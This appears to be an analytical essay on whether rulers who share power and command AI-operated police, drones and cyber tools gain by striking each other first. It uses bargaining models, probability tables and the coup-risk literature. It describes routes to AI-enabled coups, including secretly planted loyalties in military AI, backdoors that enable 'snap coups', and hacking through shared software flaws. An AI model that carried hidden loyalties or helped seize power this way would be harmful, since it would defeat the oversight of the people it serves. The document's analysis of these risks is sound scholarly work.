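# Offense and Defense Among Rulers Who Command AI-Controlled Forces

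## Shared rule, machine forces and what an offense advantage means

Most dictators depend on a small circle of ministers, generals and security chiefs. In some regimes, such as military juntas, its members hold power on nearly equal terms. Political scientists call this circle a ruling coalition. *Concepts Slovik*, a set of student notes by Soro on the political scientist Milan Svolik, gives Svolik's definition of the coalition as the people who support a dictator and, jointly with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. A co-ruler is any member of that group, including the dictator.

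Machine forces are police, drones, robots or cyber tools that AI operates in place of people. They obey whoever holds command authority, the recognized power to give orders the machines will follow, which usually depends on credentials or keys. If each co-ruler commands such forces, would one be better off attacking a colleague before the colleague attacks him? No known government works this way, so most of the evidence comes from research on states, armies and ordinary coups, and it applies only partly to co-rulers.

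### Coups, purges and who carries them out

No higher authority enforces the agreements that members of a ruling coalition make with each other. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik therefore assumes that political influence needs a credible threat of violence behind it. The dictator can use his position to take more power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition may try to deter him by threatening a coup. According to Faisal's student notes, *Concepts Svolik*, Svolik uses "coup" to mean the overthrow of a dictator by elites from his own circle.

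In a purge, by contrast, the ruler forcibly removes a member of the coalition. Coups and purges are both common. Dictators lose office to coups more often than in any other way, and the dataset accompanying *Purging Militaries* records 1,007 military purges from 1965 to 2005, across 566 leaders and 116 authoritarian countries. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when those rivals' ability to mount a coup is temporarily low than when the danger from them is greatest.

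Neither word fits well between co-rulers of similar rank, because neither man is clearly the other's subordinate. "First strike" covers both cases and means a surprise attempt to kill, capture or disarm a co-ruler before he acts.

Until now, rulers have always needed people to carry out a first strike and to stay in power afterwards. A ruler who wants a colleague arrested must find officers willing to do it, and any of them may refuse, warn the victim or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that machines loyal to a single person would remove this dependence on people. It would probably shrink rather than disappear, because people would still have to build, repair and supply the machines and maintain their software.

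The police forces and armies of late 2026 are far from this. People still make the arrests, hold the buildings and guard the leaders. Armies fly drones in great numbers, but crews arm, launch and repair them, and a pilot usually steers them for most of the flight. Police officers mostly operate their drones and robots by remote control. Davidson and colleagues judged in April 2025 that AI would need to be far more capable than it was then to notably raise the risk of a coup. That judgement now seems to hold less well for cyber tools than for robots. AI has improved quickly at software work, including breaking into computers, so cyber tools are the part of a machine force closest to existing. A robot that can do everything a palace guard does seems further off.

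### What it means for the offense to have the advantage

Students of war call the general form of the problem the offense-defense balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the theory to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who set it out in 1978. Jervis said the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

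Jervis saw that the idea of an offense advantage combines two questions. The first is whether a defender must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. The answer to the first mainly affects arms races, and the answer to the second mainly affects what happens in a crisis.

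The political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a ruler spends 100 million on guards and a rival would have to spend 300 million to get past them, the ratio is 3 and defending is cheap. If the rival can get past them for 50 million, the ratio is 0.5 and guards are a poor investment.

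Lohn repeats an old rule of thumb that an invader on land needs about three times the defender's strength. Many writers believe that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict, though there is no consensus. Lohn also warns that people use "offense advantage" to mean quite different things, including the incentive to attack, the expense, the size of the damage and plain inconvenience, and he doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. Evidence for an advantage in one sense does not establish it in another. If AI makes hacking cheaper, for instance, a ruler may still be no better off for attacking first.

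The definition needs adjusting for co-rulers because they would not fight over territory. For co-rulers of equal means, the offense-defense balance is how hard it is to strike a colleague successfully compared with surviving such a strike. A ruler's first-strike advantage is his chance of winning if he strikes first minus his chance of winning if his colleague strikes first.

"Equal means" excludes cases where one side wins simply because its forces are stronger. A security chief with ten times as many drones as the finance minister will probably beat him whoever moves first, so his victory is not evidence that drones favor attack. The test is whether the one who moves first still tends to win when the two men have the same forces or swap places.

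### When striking pays

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, supplies the arithmetic. He wrote about two states in a dispute, but the set-up needs little beyond two parties and no authority above them. Let everything the two rulers share be worth 1, and let *x* be one ruler's share under peace. If they fight, he wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing, and the fight costs him *c* either way. Striking is therefore worth *p* − *c* to him on average, and he gains by it if

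*p* − *c* > *x*.

Suppose a ruler has a share of 0.5 and a strike costs him 0.2. If he would win with probability 0.6, he can expect 0.4 from a strike, which is less than he has, so peace holds. If he would win with probability 0.9, he can expect 0.7, and peace fails. He breaks even when his probability of winning is 0.7.

Fearon measures the cost of a fight, including damage and danger, relative to the prize, so a ruler who sees little to gain from his colleague's share assigns a higher cost to the same fight. The calculation also assumes that he does not particularly dislike gambling, which is doubtful when his life is at stake. If he instead values a share of power by its square root, half of the power is worth about 0.71 to him and all of it is still worth 1. A strike with a 0.9 chance of success is still worth 0.7 after the cost, so he would now narrowly prefer to leave his colleague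 alone.

Peace holds only if both rulers prefer it to striking first. Suppose two equally strong rulers dispute a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.2. If each wins with probability 0.6 when striking first and 0.4 when striking second, each expects 0.4 from a first strike, and any split that gives both more than 0.4 will hold. If the first striker's chance rises to 0.9, each needs at least 0.7 to keep the peace, but there is only 1 to divide. Fearon's general rule is that no peaceful division can hold once the first-strike advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs. Those costs are 0.4 in both examples, while the advantage is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

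The same calculation shows why superiority is a different problem from first-strike advantage. Suppose one ruler would win nine times in ten no matter who started the fight. His first-strike advantage is zero, but he would reject an even split because a strike is worth 0.7 to him. He would accept a split of 0.8 to 0.2, which gives him more than he could expect from fighting. The weaker ruler would still keep something, whereas a strike of his own would be worth less than nothing. A lopsided balance of strength may therefore lead to a lopsided bargain without violence, while two equals who would each win by going first have no bargain that either could trust. Sudduth's purges look more like the case of superiority, except that the dictator's lead is temporary, which gives him a reason to use it while it lasts.

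Fearon illustrates the trap with two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other by stealth. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually keep cooperation going by punishing whoever cheats, but here the man who trusted wrongly is dead and can't punish anyone.

He distinguishes this from two other meanings of "offensive advantage." New weapons might make attacking take fewer resources than defending without improving the attacker's odds, which narrows the range of workable bargains but does not create the gunslingers' problem. Or they could make total victory and total defeat both more likely and stalemate rarer, in which case everyone would fear fighting more and peace may become more secure. A drone that kills faster is therefore not evidence of a first-strike advantage until someone shows that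 it raises the odds of the ruler who uses it first.

Fearon himself doubts that a first-strike advantage often starts wars on its own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning that somebody would always want to attack, whatever diplomats agreed. He points out that such reasoning would have been odd, since they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage shrinks the set of possible bargains and so makes other disputes more dangerous. Co-rulers who replaced soldiers with machines over a few years would be less reassured by their record of peace, because it would date from before the change.

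The condition also assumes that a ruler who holds back keeps his share. If he is sure that his colleague is about to strike, holding back is worth only his chance of surviving the blow. In the mild case above, that is 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2, against 0.4 for striking first. So an advantage too small to upset the peace between rulers who trust each other can still give one of them reason to strike first once that trust has gone, which is why the literature on nuclear war gives a good deal of attention to warnings and false alarms.

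### Telling guards from attackers

Jervis asked whether offense or defense has the advantage, and also whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbors. Peaceful states can recognize one another by what they buy, and an aggressor reveals his intentions early because he has to acquire offensive weapons before he can attack.

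Machine forces do badly on this test. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes advanced AI as dual-use and, with some exceptions, neutral between attack and defense; which way it leans depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. The paper is about harm to society at large, but the point readily applies to two rivals. The drones that patrol a minister's residence could fly to a colleague's on a different order, and software that finds weaknesses in his own network so that his staff can repair them will find the same weaknesses in other networks. A co-ruler who sees a colleague double his guard therefore learns very little about that colleague's plans.

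Some protection remains recognizably defensive. Hardening makes a ruler, site or system harder to destroy or break into, and a thick wall does not directly threaten anyone. Redundancy means keeping spare leaders, sites, networks or forces so that no single loss is fatal. A spare command post is fairly harmless, but redundancy can threaten others when the spares are weapons, such as a squadron of armed drones.

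### The course of a strike

A strike passes through preparation, launch, detection, response and completion. During preparation, the attacker assembles forces and access, and the target may learn of it. Launch is the first hostile act. The detection delay is the time from launch until the target notices. A response is anything the target then does, such as fleeing, locking his systems or ordering a counterattack. The strike is complete when he can no longer respond. Decision time is the time from detection to completion.

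A ruler's decision time is the time a strike needs to cut him off from his forces minus the time he takes to detect it. If the strike needs ten minutes and he notices after seven, he has three minutes left. If his staff need two minutes to confirm the alarm and two more to get an order through, he loses, even though he was warned and his forces were intact. Hardening that stretches the strike to fifteen minutes gives him eight, so he can respond with time to spare. If detection takes longer than the strike, he has no decision time, and only what he arranged beforehand can help him.

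Short decision time creates what strategists call use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to attack on an unconfirmed warning because a ruler who waits could lose his forces or his life. The pressure is greatest when forces are easy to destroy before they move. Jervis noted that bombers and missiles do not create this pressure if an enemy can hit them only after launch.

### How co-rulers differ from states

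States owe much of their safety to geography. Distance gives a defender time, and an attacker who must cross open ground, a river or a mountain range arrives tired and in small groups. At the end of the nineteenth century Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan as a buffer for British India because it had few roads and no railways, so Russia could not make full use of its larger numbers there. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which hampered any army that crossed the border in either direction.

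Co-rulers have no border between them. They work in one capital, often in one building, and their guards may stand in the same corridor. A strike by one on another covers little ground, so it already takes little time, and co-rulers are used to seeing each other's forces move through the city.

They are also likely to share networks and suppliers. If one company provides the control software for everybody's drones, a weakness in that software is a shared flaw, one common to many systems, and a single attack can defeat them all. A ruler may own several spare forces and still lose them all at once. Separate suppliers and incompatible systems would be the nearest equivalent to the Russian gauge, although they will be inconvenient for rulers who have to run a state together.

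The stakes also differ. A state that loses a battle can retreat and fight on, but a ruler whom a colleague has killed or locked out of his command system has usually lost everything at once, so his position is closer to the gunslinger's than to that of most states. The arithmetic above also involves only two players, while a ruling coalition often has more, and a ruler who beats one colleague still has to face the others.

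## The case that the first striker wins

No single writer on AI has made the full case for striking a co-ruler first. Those who come closest ask how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, and they say little about rulers who already share one. Their reasoning still contains most of the argument. In its strongest form, the argument is that a ruler whose forces are machines can strike every colleague who matters within the same few minutes, without anyone's consent, and that those he removes will never be able to retaliate. Since his colleagues can work this out too, the argument concludes that waiting is the most dangerous thing any of them can do.

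### Why machines might favor the first move

The case starts with speed. Someone who plots an ordinary coup has to brief officers, move troops and wait for news, which gives his target time to notice. Machines can start as soon as an order reaches them. Davidson and colleagues expect future AI systems that outdo the best human experts to plan quickly too. They calculate that a system that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do about thirty days of human thinking in a day. But a strike could be much slower than that and still finish before a minister's bodyguards work out what is happening.

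Machines can also attack many targets at once. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level system, provided AI by then needs no more computing power than a brain does for the same work. In a ruling coalition of, say, ten members, even a tiny share of those copies would let one ruler prepare a separate attack on each colleague and start them all at the same moment. People often learn they are in danger when someone else is attacked, and simultaneous attacks would remove that warning.

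A ruler also does not have to persuade machines to join an attack, and fear will not make them stop partway through. But Davidson and colleagues think that armies are more likely to deploy AI that nobody trained for coups than AI that somebody did, so a plotter might not know in advance whether his machines would carry out an attack on a minister as they would any other order. A ruler who had built his own guard would be more certain of how it would respond.

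Finally, a removed ruler gets no second chance, as with Fearon's gunslingers, and machines could make his defeat more complete. A murdered general's soldiers may rally to his deputy, whereas drones that took orders only from him may stop. AI could also make winning more valuable. Plotters normally owe something to the officers who helped them, but Davidson and colleagues point out that someone who holds power through AI could later replace even his closest allies with it. In Fearon's arithmetic, a larger prize can make a strike more tempting even if its chance of success stays the same.

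### Four routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues make the fullest version of the argument in a report for Forethought, a research organization. They describe four routes to a coup with military AI: a flawed command structure, secret loyalties, hacking and the secret build-up of a new force. Only the build-up could work in a country that had not already deployed such AI widely. They add that the plotter might need only a fraction of the armed forces by any route, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

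In a flawed command structure, military AI puts one person's orders above everything else. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who insists, during tensions with a foreign rival, that robots must obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but do not make clear which comes first when the two conflict.

Co-rulers each already have machines that obey them, so the advantage of striking first depends on who can override the others' orders. If only the president can override every machine, he can disarm his colleagues by sending a message, and they can't do the same to him. If two ministers can each cancel the other's command authority, the outcome depends almost entirely on who acts first, and even with equal forces, the one who acted a minute earlier would win outright.

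Machines with secret loyalties appear to serve their official commander but actually serve someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant such loyalties. He could have each generation of AI build the same hidden loyalty into the next, until the army deployed the result. For this to work among co-rulers, one of them would need control over whoever supplies the others' machines. His colleagues' guards would then already be loyal to him. An auditor with a new test could expose the loyalty years later, so a ruler who fears that has a reason to use his advantage soon.

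The argument about hacking carries over most directly. Davidson and colleagues think an attacker could break into many military systems at once, disabling some and taking control of others, if the attacker had far better cyber tools than everyone else or if most of the systems shared the same flaws. Shared flaws could arise without anyone intending them if AI systems from a single company designed most of a country's weapons in a hurry and reused the same software throughout.

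Capturing an enemy's weapons gives an attacker a larger advantage than disabling them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that a cyberattack, unlike other forms of warfare, can transfer the victim's military power to the attacker. Suppose two rulers have 100 drones each. If one disables 50 of the other's drones, he leads by two to one. If he captures those 50 instead, he leads by 150 to 50, the three-to-one superiority an invader needs under the old rule of thumb.

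A ruler can secretly build up force without access to anyone else's machines. A head of state or senior officer could abuse the procurement system to assemble a private guard, or a company with many robots could convert its factories to make weapons. Today such a project needs many workers, any of whom might talk. Co-rulers who each have a ministry and a budget could each attempt a smaller version. The danger comes when one of them is ahead but expects to lose the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the equivalent among states, where a leading power that expects its rivals to acquire the same defenses may feel pressed to strike while it still has the advantage.

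### Snap coups, and what Davidson has said since

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts' predictions about advanced AI into three camps. One, which they call the dominance doctrine, is an extreme version of this idea. It holds that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest people in every field, will be able to neutralize all opponents with little effort or risk. Amadori and colleagues add that the winning state might be internally unstable, because whoever controlled the system could subvert any political or military authority. This could allow what they call "snap coups", for example through a backdoor that an engineer or an intruder plants in the AI.

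The passage on this phrase is only a few sentences long and cites Davidson and colleagues' report among its sources, so it adds little independent support. Its argument also depends on superintelligence, which two ministers would not need to fight each other with drones.

Davidson later qualified his argument in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview with Filan. He said that controlling 10 percent of an army would be enough for a plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing in the confusion. But he thought success much less clear if a rival company's AI controlled half of the military. He also expected a real army to use hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, so getting them all to secretly obey one plotter might be too hard. He put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a figure he called "very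 made up".

*The Coup That Arrived Early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the report by Davidson and colleagues stopped looking like speculation when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, less than a year after the report came out. That claim seems too strong for the four routes. Better AI may well bring the hacking route closer, but a hacker still needs armed machines that can hold a building without people, and armies have hardly begun to deploy those.

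### Being ahead and being first

In the dominance doctrine, "first" means the first to build the technology. Someone with such a large lead would win no matter who attacked first, so the doctrine describes superiority and gives two equal rulers no reason to rush to strike first.

Much of the Forethought argument is similar. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a few people gaining exclusive access to the best AI. They accept that if everyone had it, different actors could keep each other in check and a takeover would still be hard. In the interview with Filan, Davidson thought China and Russia were at particular risk because their leaders start from such a strong position.

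When co-rulers are equals, neither has an exclusive lead or the much better tools that some hacking relies on. A shared flaw still favors the first striker, because two rulers with equally good tools can each find a weakness that both their forces have. So does the power to cancel a colleague's command authority, if both rulers have it. These advantages come from how the rulers have connected their forces, so buying more drones would not remove them.

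Surprise also remains an advantage, but a weaker one when rulers are evenly matched, because each can use AI to watch the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that better surveillance could help expose a group plotting a coup. They also think drones may favor the offense, since a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. But a cheaper attack does not necessarily give an advantage to whoever launches first.

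Davidson's remark about the 90 percent that do nothing suggests that the most important factor between equals may be how a ruler's machines behave once he stops giving orders. Suppose a surprise attack kills the rival ruler with probability 0.8, a dead ruler's machines stand idle, and a ruler who survives the attack goes on to win. The ruler who strikes first then wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, although their forces are identical. This first-strike advantage of 0.6 exceeds the 0.4 that any peaceful division can withstand, given the costs of 0.2 each used earlier. If a dead ruler's machines fought on instead, killing him would no longer decide the war, and the advantage would shrink.

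Davidson suggested to Filan that an army could put two companies' AI into each robot, with one steering it and the other able to shut it down. This looks like a sound precaution against a single plotter. But if two co-rulers each held a shutdown switch, each could stop the other's bodyguards as easily as his attackers. The arrangement would protect them only if neither could lose his switch before using it.

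### How many rivals a striker must remove

Ruling coalitions usually have more than two members, and a strike that leaves one rival alive and armed may be worse for the striker than no strike. Suppose he has a 0.9 chance of removing each rival, independently of the others. His chance of removing two rivals is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For five rivals it is 0.59, and for ten it is 0.35, so against ten he will probably miss at least one.

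| Chance of removing each rival | All of 2 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

To have a 90% chance of defeating all ten rivals, the first striker must have about a 99% chance against each. Nobody has shown that machines can succeed that reliably against guarded people who have reason to expect an attack.

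The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that the attacks succeed or fail independently, and the true chance of a clean sweep could be higher or lower. If all ten rivals rely on the same software and the attack exploits one shared flaw, it might work against all of them with probability 0.9 and against none otherwise. The chance of a clean sweep is then 0.9 however many rivals there are, so rulers who all buy from one supplier give up much of the safety they would otherwise get from being numerous. If the attacks come one after another, an early failure will alert the remaining targets, and later attempts will be less likely to succeed than in the table.

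Larger coalitions are also less safe than the table suggests, because each member has less to lose. Equal shares of power add up to 1, and a strike reduces the striker's payoff by 0.2, as before. He ends up with no power unless he removes every rival. With two rivals his share is 0.33, and a strike is worth 0.81 − 0.2, or 0.61. With ten rivals his share is only 0.09, and a strike is worth 0.15 even though it usually fails. Both strikes are worth more than his share. If he dislikes gambling and values power by its square root, he would still strike two rivals, but only narrowly (0.61 against 0.58). He would not strike five (0.39 against 0.41), and he would not come close to striking ten.

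A believer in the first strike can reply that the striker doesn't need to remove every rival. If only two of the ten command forces that could stop him, he needs to remove only those two, and his chance of success is back to 0.81. The other eight may accept the result once they see who has won. This is a good reply when the coalition is lopsided, such as when the army and the secret police hold nearly all the weapons.

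When ten rulers have equal forces, the striker can't single out a strongest rival, but he might still tolerate one or two survivors. On the same assumptions, he leaves at most one rival standing with probability 0.74 and at most two with probability 0.93. Two survivors would have twice his forces if they combined, unless he had captured the machines of the rivals he removed. Whether they would combine or each try to make terms with him probably matters more to his prospects than further improving the accuracy of his strikes.

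## The case that a protected ruler survives

A first strike has to succeed almost at once. If the target is still alive an hour later and still controls some of his machines, the striker faces a warned opponent who may be nearly as strong as he is. The striker has also lost what he would have gained from peace. So protection can work without stopping every attack, as long as the ruler will probably survive the first few minutes with some forces left and the other rulers know it.

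The defender has advantages that an attacker can't copy. He chooses where he works and sleeps and can prepare those places for years, while the attacker has to get past defenses he has only partly seen, usually at the first attempt. Lohn notes that the defense has historically had the advantage in military affairs generally. On the most optimistic view, AI increases that advantage because machines can keep watch without tiring and can't be bribed.

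### Slowing the strike down

Protection gives a ruler more decision time. In the earlier example, he had three minutes left and needed four.

Hardened sites, with thick walls and guards posted at several depths, make the strike itself take longer. The software equivalent is to repair weaknesses before an attacker can use them, and Davidson and colleagues want governments to use powerful AI hacking tools to do this before the tools spread. But a minister who survives in a sealed bunker and loses communications has probably lost his office, so the link to his forces needs as much hardening as the bunker.

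Hiding and decoys force an attacker to search for the ruler or divide his forces. Suppose a ruler might be in any of four buildings and his rival has 100 drones. The rival can send all of them to one building, with a one-in-four chance of finding him there, or send 25 to each and face the guards there with a quarter of his force. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes an attacker using deception to the same effect before the Normandy landings, when a long Allied disinformation campaign made the German army spread its troops over many possible landing points.

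Better sensors weaken this protection. In *Swords and Shields*, the security analyst Zachary Kallenborn discusses the idea that huge underwater sensor networks could locate every nuclear submarine and expose them all to a single strike, though he thinks the reality would be more complicated. Co-rulers are much easier to find than submarines because they attend the same meetings. They may be able to hide their spare command posts better than themselves.

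If each ruler commands a separate force, an attacker has to defeat the victim's machines, which takes longer than ordering them to stop. For states, Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person control enough military AI for a coup, and that some orders need approval from several senior officials. Among co-rulers, joint approval would obstruct an attack, but it could also prevent the victim from defending himself until the attacker approved. A possible compromise is to require joint approval only for orders that send machines outside their usual area, and to let each ruler defend his own compound alone.

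### What spare systems are worth

Redundancy helps protect a ruler because an attacker must disable every backup, whether those are command posts, deputies with their own keys or separate drone units. If a rival has a 0.8 probability of disabling each backup, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, he disables all five of a ruler's backups with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With ten backups, the probability falls to about 0.11.

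If there is also a 0.3 chance that the backups share a flaw that defeats all of them, the chance of losing all ten rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11, or about 0.38.

| Backups | Chance of losing all, failures independent | Chance of losing all, with a 0.3 chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

No number of backups can bring the last column below 0.3. For a ruler who already has ten, halving the chance of a shared flaw lowers his risk from 0.38 to 0.24, a larger reduction than he would get from ten more backups.

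Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) point out in *AGI and lock-in* that when a computer system stores several copies of the same data, the chance that random local damage will corrupt most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for large-scale interference. For example, if a meteor hits a computer, the data inside will be lost however it is arranged.

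This is why independent suppliers matter. If the ruler buys five backups from each of two suppliers, and each supplier's products have a separate 0.3 chance of a common flaw, his risk of losing all ten is 0.28, compared with 0.38 if one supplier makes them all. With five suppliers it is 0.23, so the second supplier provides most of the benefit. Davidson and colleagues also recommend building military AI with systems from several independent AI projects. They add in a footnote that separate organizations may still have a single point of failure if they all rely on AI from one project. Two drone makers with separate factories could then count as one supplier in this calculation.

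Assuming the same costs as before, and that a ruler who survives a first strike goes on to win, two equally strong rulers can keep the peace with an even split as long as a first strike's chance of success is at most 0.7. Three backups each are enough, even with the 0.3 chance of a shared flaw, because they lower the chance of success to 0.66. With ten each, whoever strikes first will probably lose. If the chance of a shared flaw were above 0.7, however, no number of backups would be enough.

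The weak point in this case is the assumption that a ruler who survives an attack wins. A ruler left with one drone unit out of ten may only be able to escape or take revenge. Still, likely revenge makes attacking riskier, which is why countries hide nuclear-armed submarines.

### Noticing sooner, with guards nobody can buy

Constant machine monitoring shortens the detection delay. If software that reads every camera and network log lets the ruler in the example notice an attack after two minutes instead of seven, his decision time rises from three minutes to eight. Hardening also gained him five minutes, but monitoring may well cost less.

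Finnveden and colleagues imagine an extreme version, in which a separate loyal AI watches each member of a population. They estimate that renting eight high-end AI chips cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Together, those chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching a hundred people around the clock would cost $24,000 a day, which a minister who controls a budget could afford. The price covers only the hardware, and they assume the software can do the job as well as a person.

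They also assume an institution that already dominates everyone and can put its watchers anywhere. A co-ruler can watch his own doors, staff and networks, but he can't watch inside a colleague's barracks unless the colleague agrees. His monitoring will therefore be better at detecting a launch than the preparations for one.

Machine guards remove a rival's quickest way in, which is to bribe a bodyguard. A bribed bodyguard can make the wall useless by opening the door, or switch off the alarm so that detection comes too late to matter. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish coups, which a regime's essential supporters launch or permit, from rebellions, which succeed even though those supporters resist. If loyal AI replaced the supporters, coups would disappear and a rival would have to fight his way in, which takes longer and is easier to detect.

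The same loyalty is a danger to everyone else. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that once AI has replaced the people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. So if both rulers change to machine guards, each becomes harder to betray and can attack with fewer doubts. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### What autonomous weapons have done so far

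Kallenborn observes that militaries have typically used autonomous weapons for tactical defense. Mines are the simplest example. Others are automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. The main exceptions are loitering munitions, which wait in the air for a target, especially missiles that hunt radars.

He suggests two reasons why defense may keep an advantage. Defensive weapons are likely to be cheaper, because they do not have to travel and can be designed for ground their owner already knows. Autonomous weapons are also unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and a defender can arrange the surroundings to confuse an intruder's machines. In Syria, the Russian Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its weapons were useless while it was moving.

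Both reasons apply quite well to a ruler's compound. They apply less well to a colleague's machines that already patrol the same building, since those would be on familiar ground too. The essay is undated, and its description of past use may be less relevant now that armies fly attack drones in great numbers. Kallenborn does not predict which side will gain. He thinks that will depend on which applications prove most important and how reliable they are.

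### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between attacker and defender changes when both invest more. Their intuition is that the attacker gains at first by finding gaps, then loses ground as the defender closes them, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, a wall along half a border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because the attacker can go around it.

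They build two simple models of it. In the first, an army tries to break through a front at any of ten points. Only one unit of troops fits at each point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there to get through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his forces evenly, and the attacker fills as many points as he can. If each side has *F* units, up to five, the force that breaks through is *F* × (1 − 2*F*/10). This force is 0.8 units when each side has one unit, 1.2 when each has two or three, 0.8 when each has four, and zero when each has five or more.

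The second model concerns software flaws. If a system contains ten flaws and each side finds *F* of them at random, the attacker can use only the flaws he finds that the defender has missed, which number *F* × (10 − *F*)/10 on average. That average is 0.9 when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five and zero when each finds all ten. A shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), reports the security expert Bruce Schneier's suggestion that it will eventually be feasible to find and patch every flaw in a piece of software. According to the article, AI tools will probably help attackers first, but they would favor the defender sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

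The pattern appears when four conditions hold:

- a fully covered point is safe;
- the defender can eventually cover every point;
- some gaps remain at lower spending;
- the attacker fails overall if he fails everywhere.

Missile defense probably breaks the second condition. Interceptors miss, and they interfere with each other if a defender fires too many. If each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of stopping its missile, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred facing a hundred let through twenty. The effect of drone swarms is less clear. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that large enough swarms would favor the defense.

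### Whether the reasoning holds in one capital

Protecting a ruler means covering far fewer approaches than protecting a country's border, so he might reach the safe end of the curve on an ordinary ministry's budget. This is probably the theory's best argument that he survives, and it seems fairly strong when he is in a fixed building.

The invasion model fits attacks on people and networks less well. It assumes that the attacker has to cross a line, and a colleague whose guards stand in the same corridor as the ruler has already crossed it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave out first-strike advantage and model only one round of fighting. They suspect that more rounds would not change the pattern, but did not explore this in depth. In a footnote, they cite Johnson and MacKay's suggestion that defense may be harder in conflicts between small societies, such as hunter-gatherer groups, than between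 countries. A palace feud is closer to a conflict between small societies, at least until each side has thousands of drones.

The average number of flaws available to an attacker can also understate the danger. An army that breaks through with a small force may achieve little, but one good flaw may be enough to disarm a ruler. When each side finds eight of the ten flaws, the attacker knows an average of only 1.6 flaws that the ruler has missed, well below the peak of 2.5. Yet the chance that he knows at least one is 98%, and it is still 90% when each side finds nine. If a single flaw is fatal, a ruler is barely safer until he has found nearly all of them, and each software update may add more.

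In the models, both sides also increase their spending together, which co-rulers may not do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that as AI gets cheaper to train, more people gain any given ability, while the biggest spenders stay ahead and find new abilities first. In a zero-sum contest, even a small lead can bring outsized rewards. They add that leaders lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Defense would reach such a ceiling once a network had no flaws left to find. A ruler with the second-best AI would have reason to worry until then, but could eventually be as safe as one with the best.

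Two models from 2026 disagree about whether a defender can become safe by spending enough on protection. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender first decides how quickly to find and repair flaws, and the attacker then responds. If the defender finds and repairs them quickly enough, the attacker gives up. That much protection is worth buying if the possible loss is large compared with the cost of speeding up either task, so a ruler who could lose his life would presumably pay for it.

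*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is less encouraging. In its model, part of the attacker's AI erodes the defender's AI, so each dollar the defender adds also makes the attacker's next dollar more productive, and an early defensive lead can shrink. This seems more realistic for a machine guard, since an attacker can target the guard itself. But the result concerns the return on each side's next dollar and does not establish who wins.

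### When a guard looks like an army

A colleague may see a ruler's protection as preparation for an attack, and may be right, since a private guard can be the start of a secret build-up. Kallenborn similarly argues that an army's tactical defenses can support an offensive by protecting the invaders from the defender's response. Even a ruler who adds no weapons can become more dangerous by protecting himself better, because he has less to fear from retaliation.

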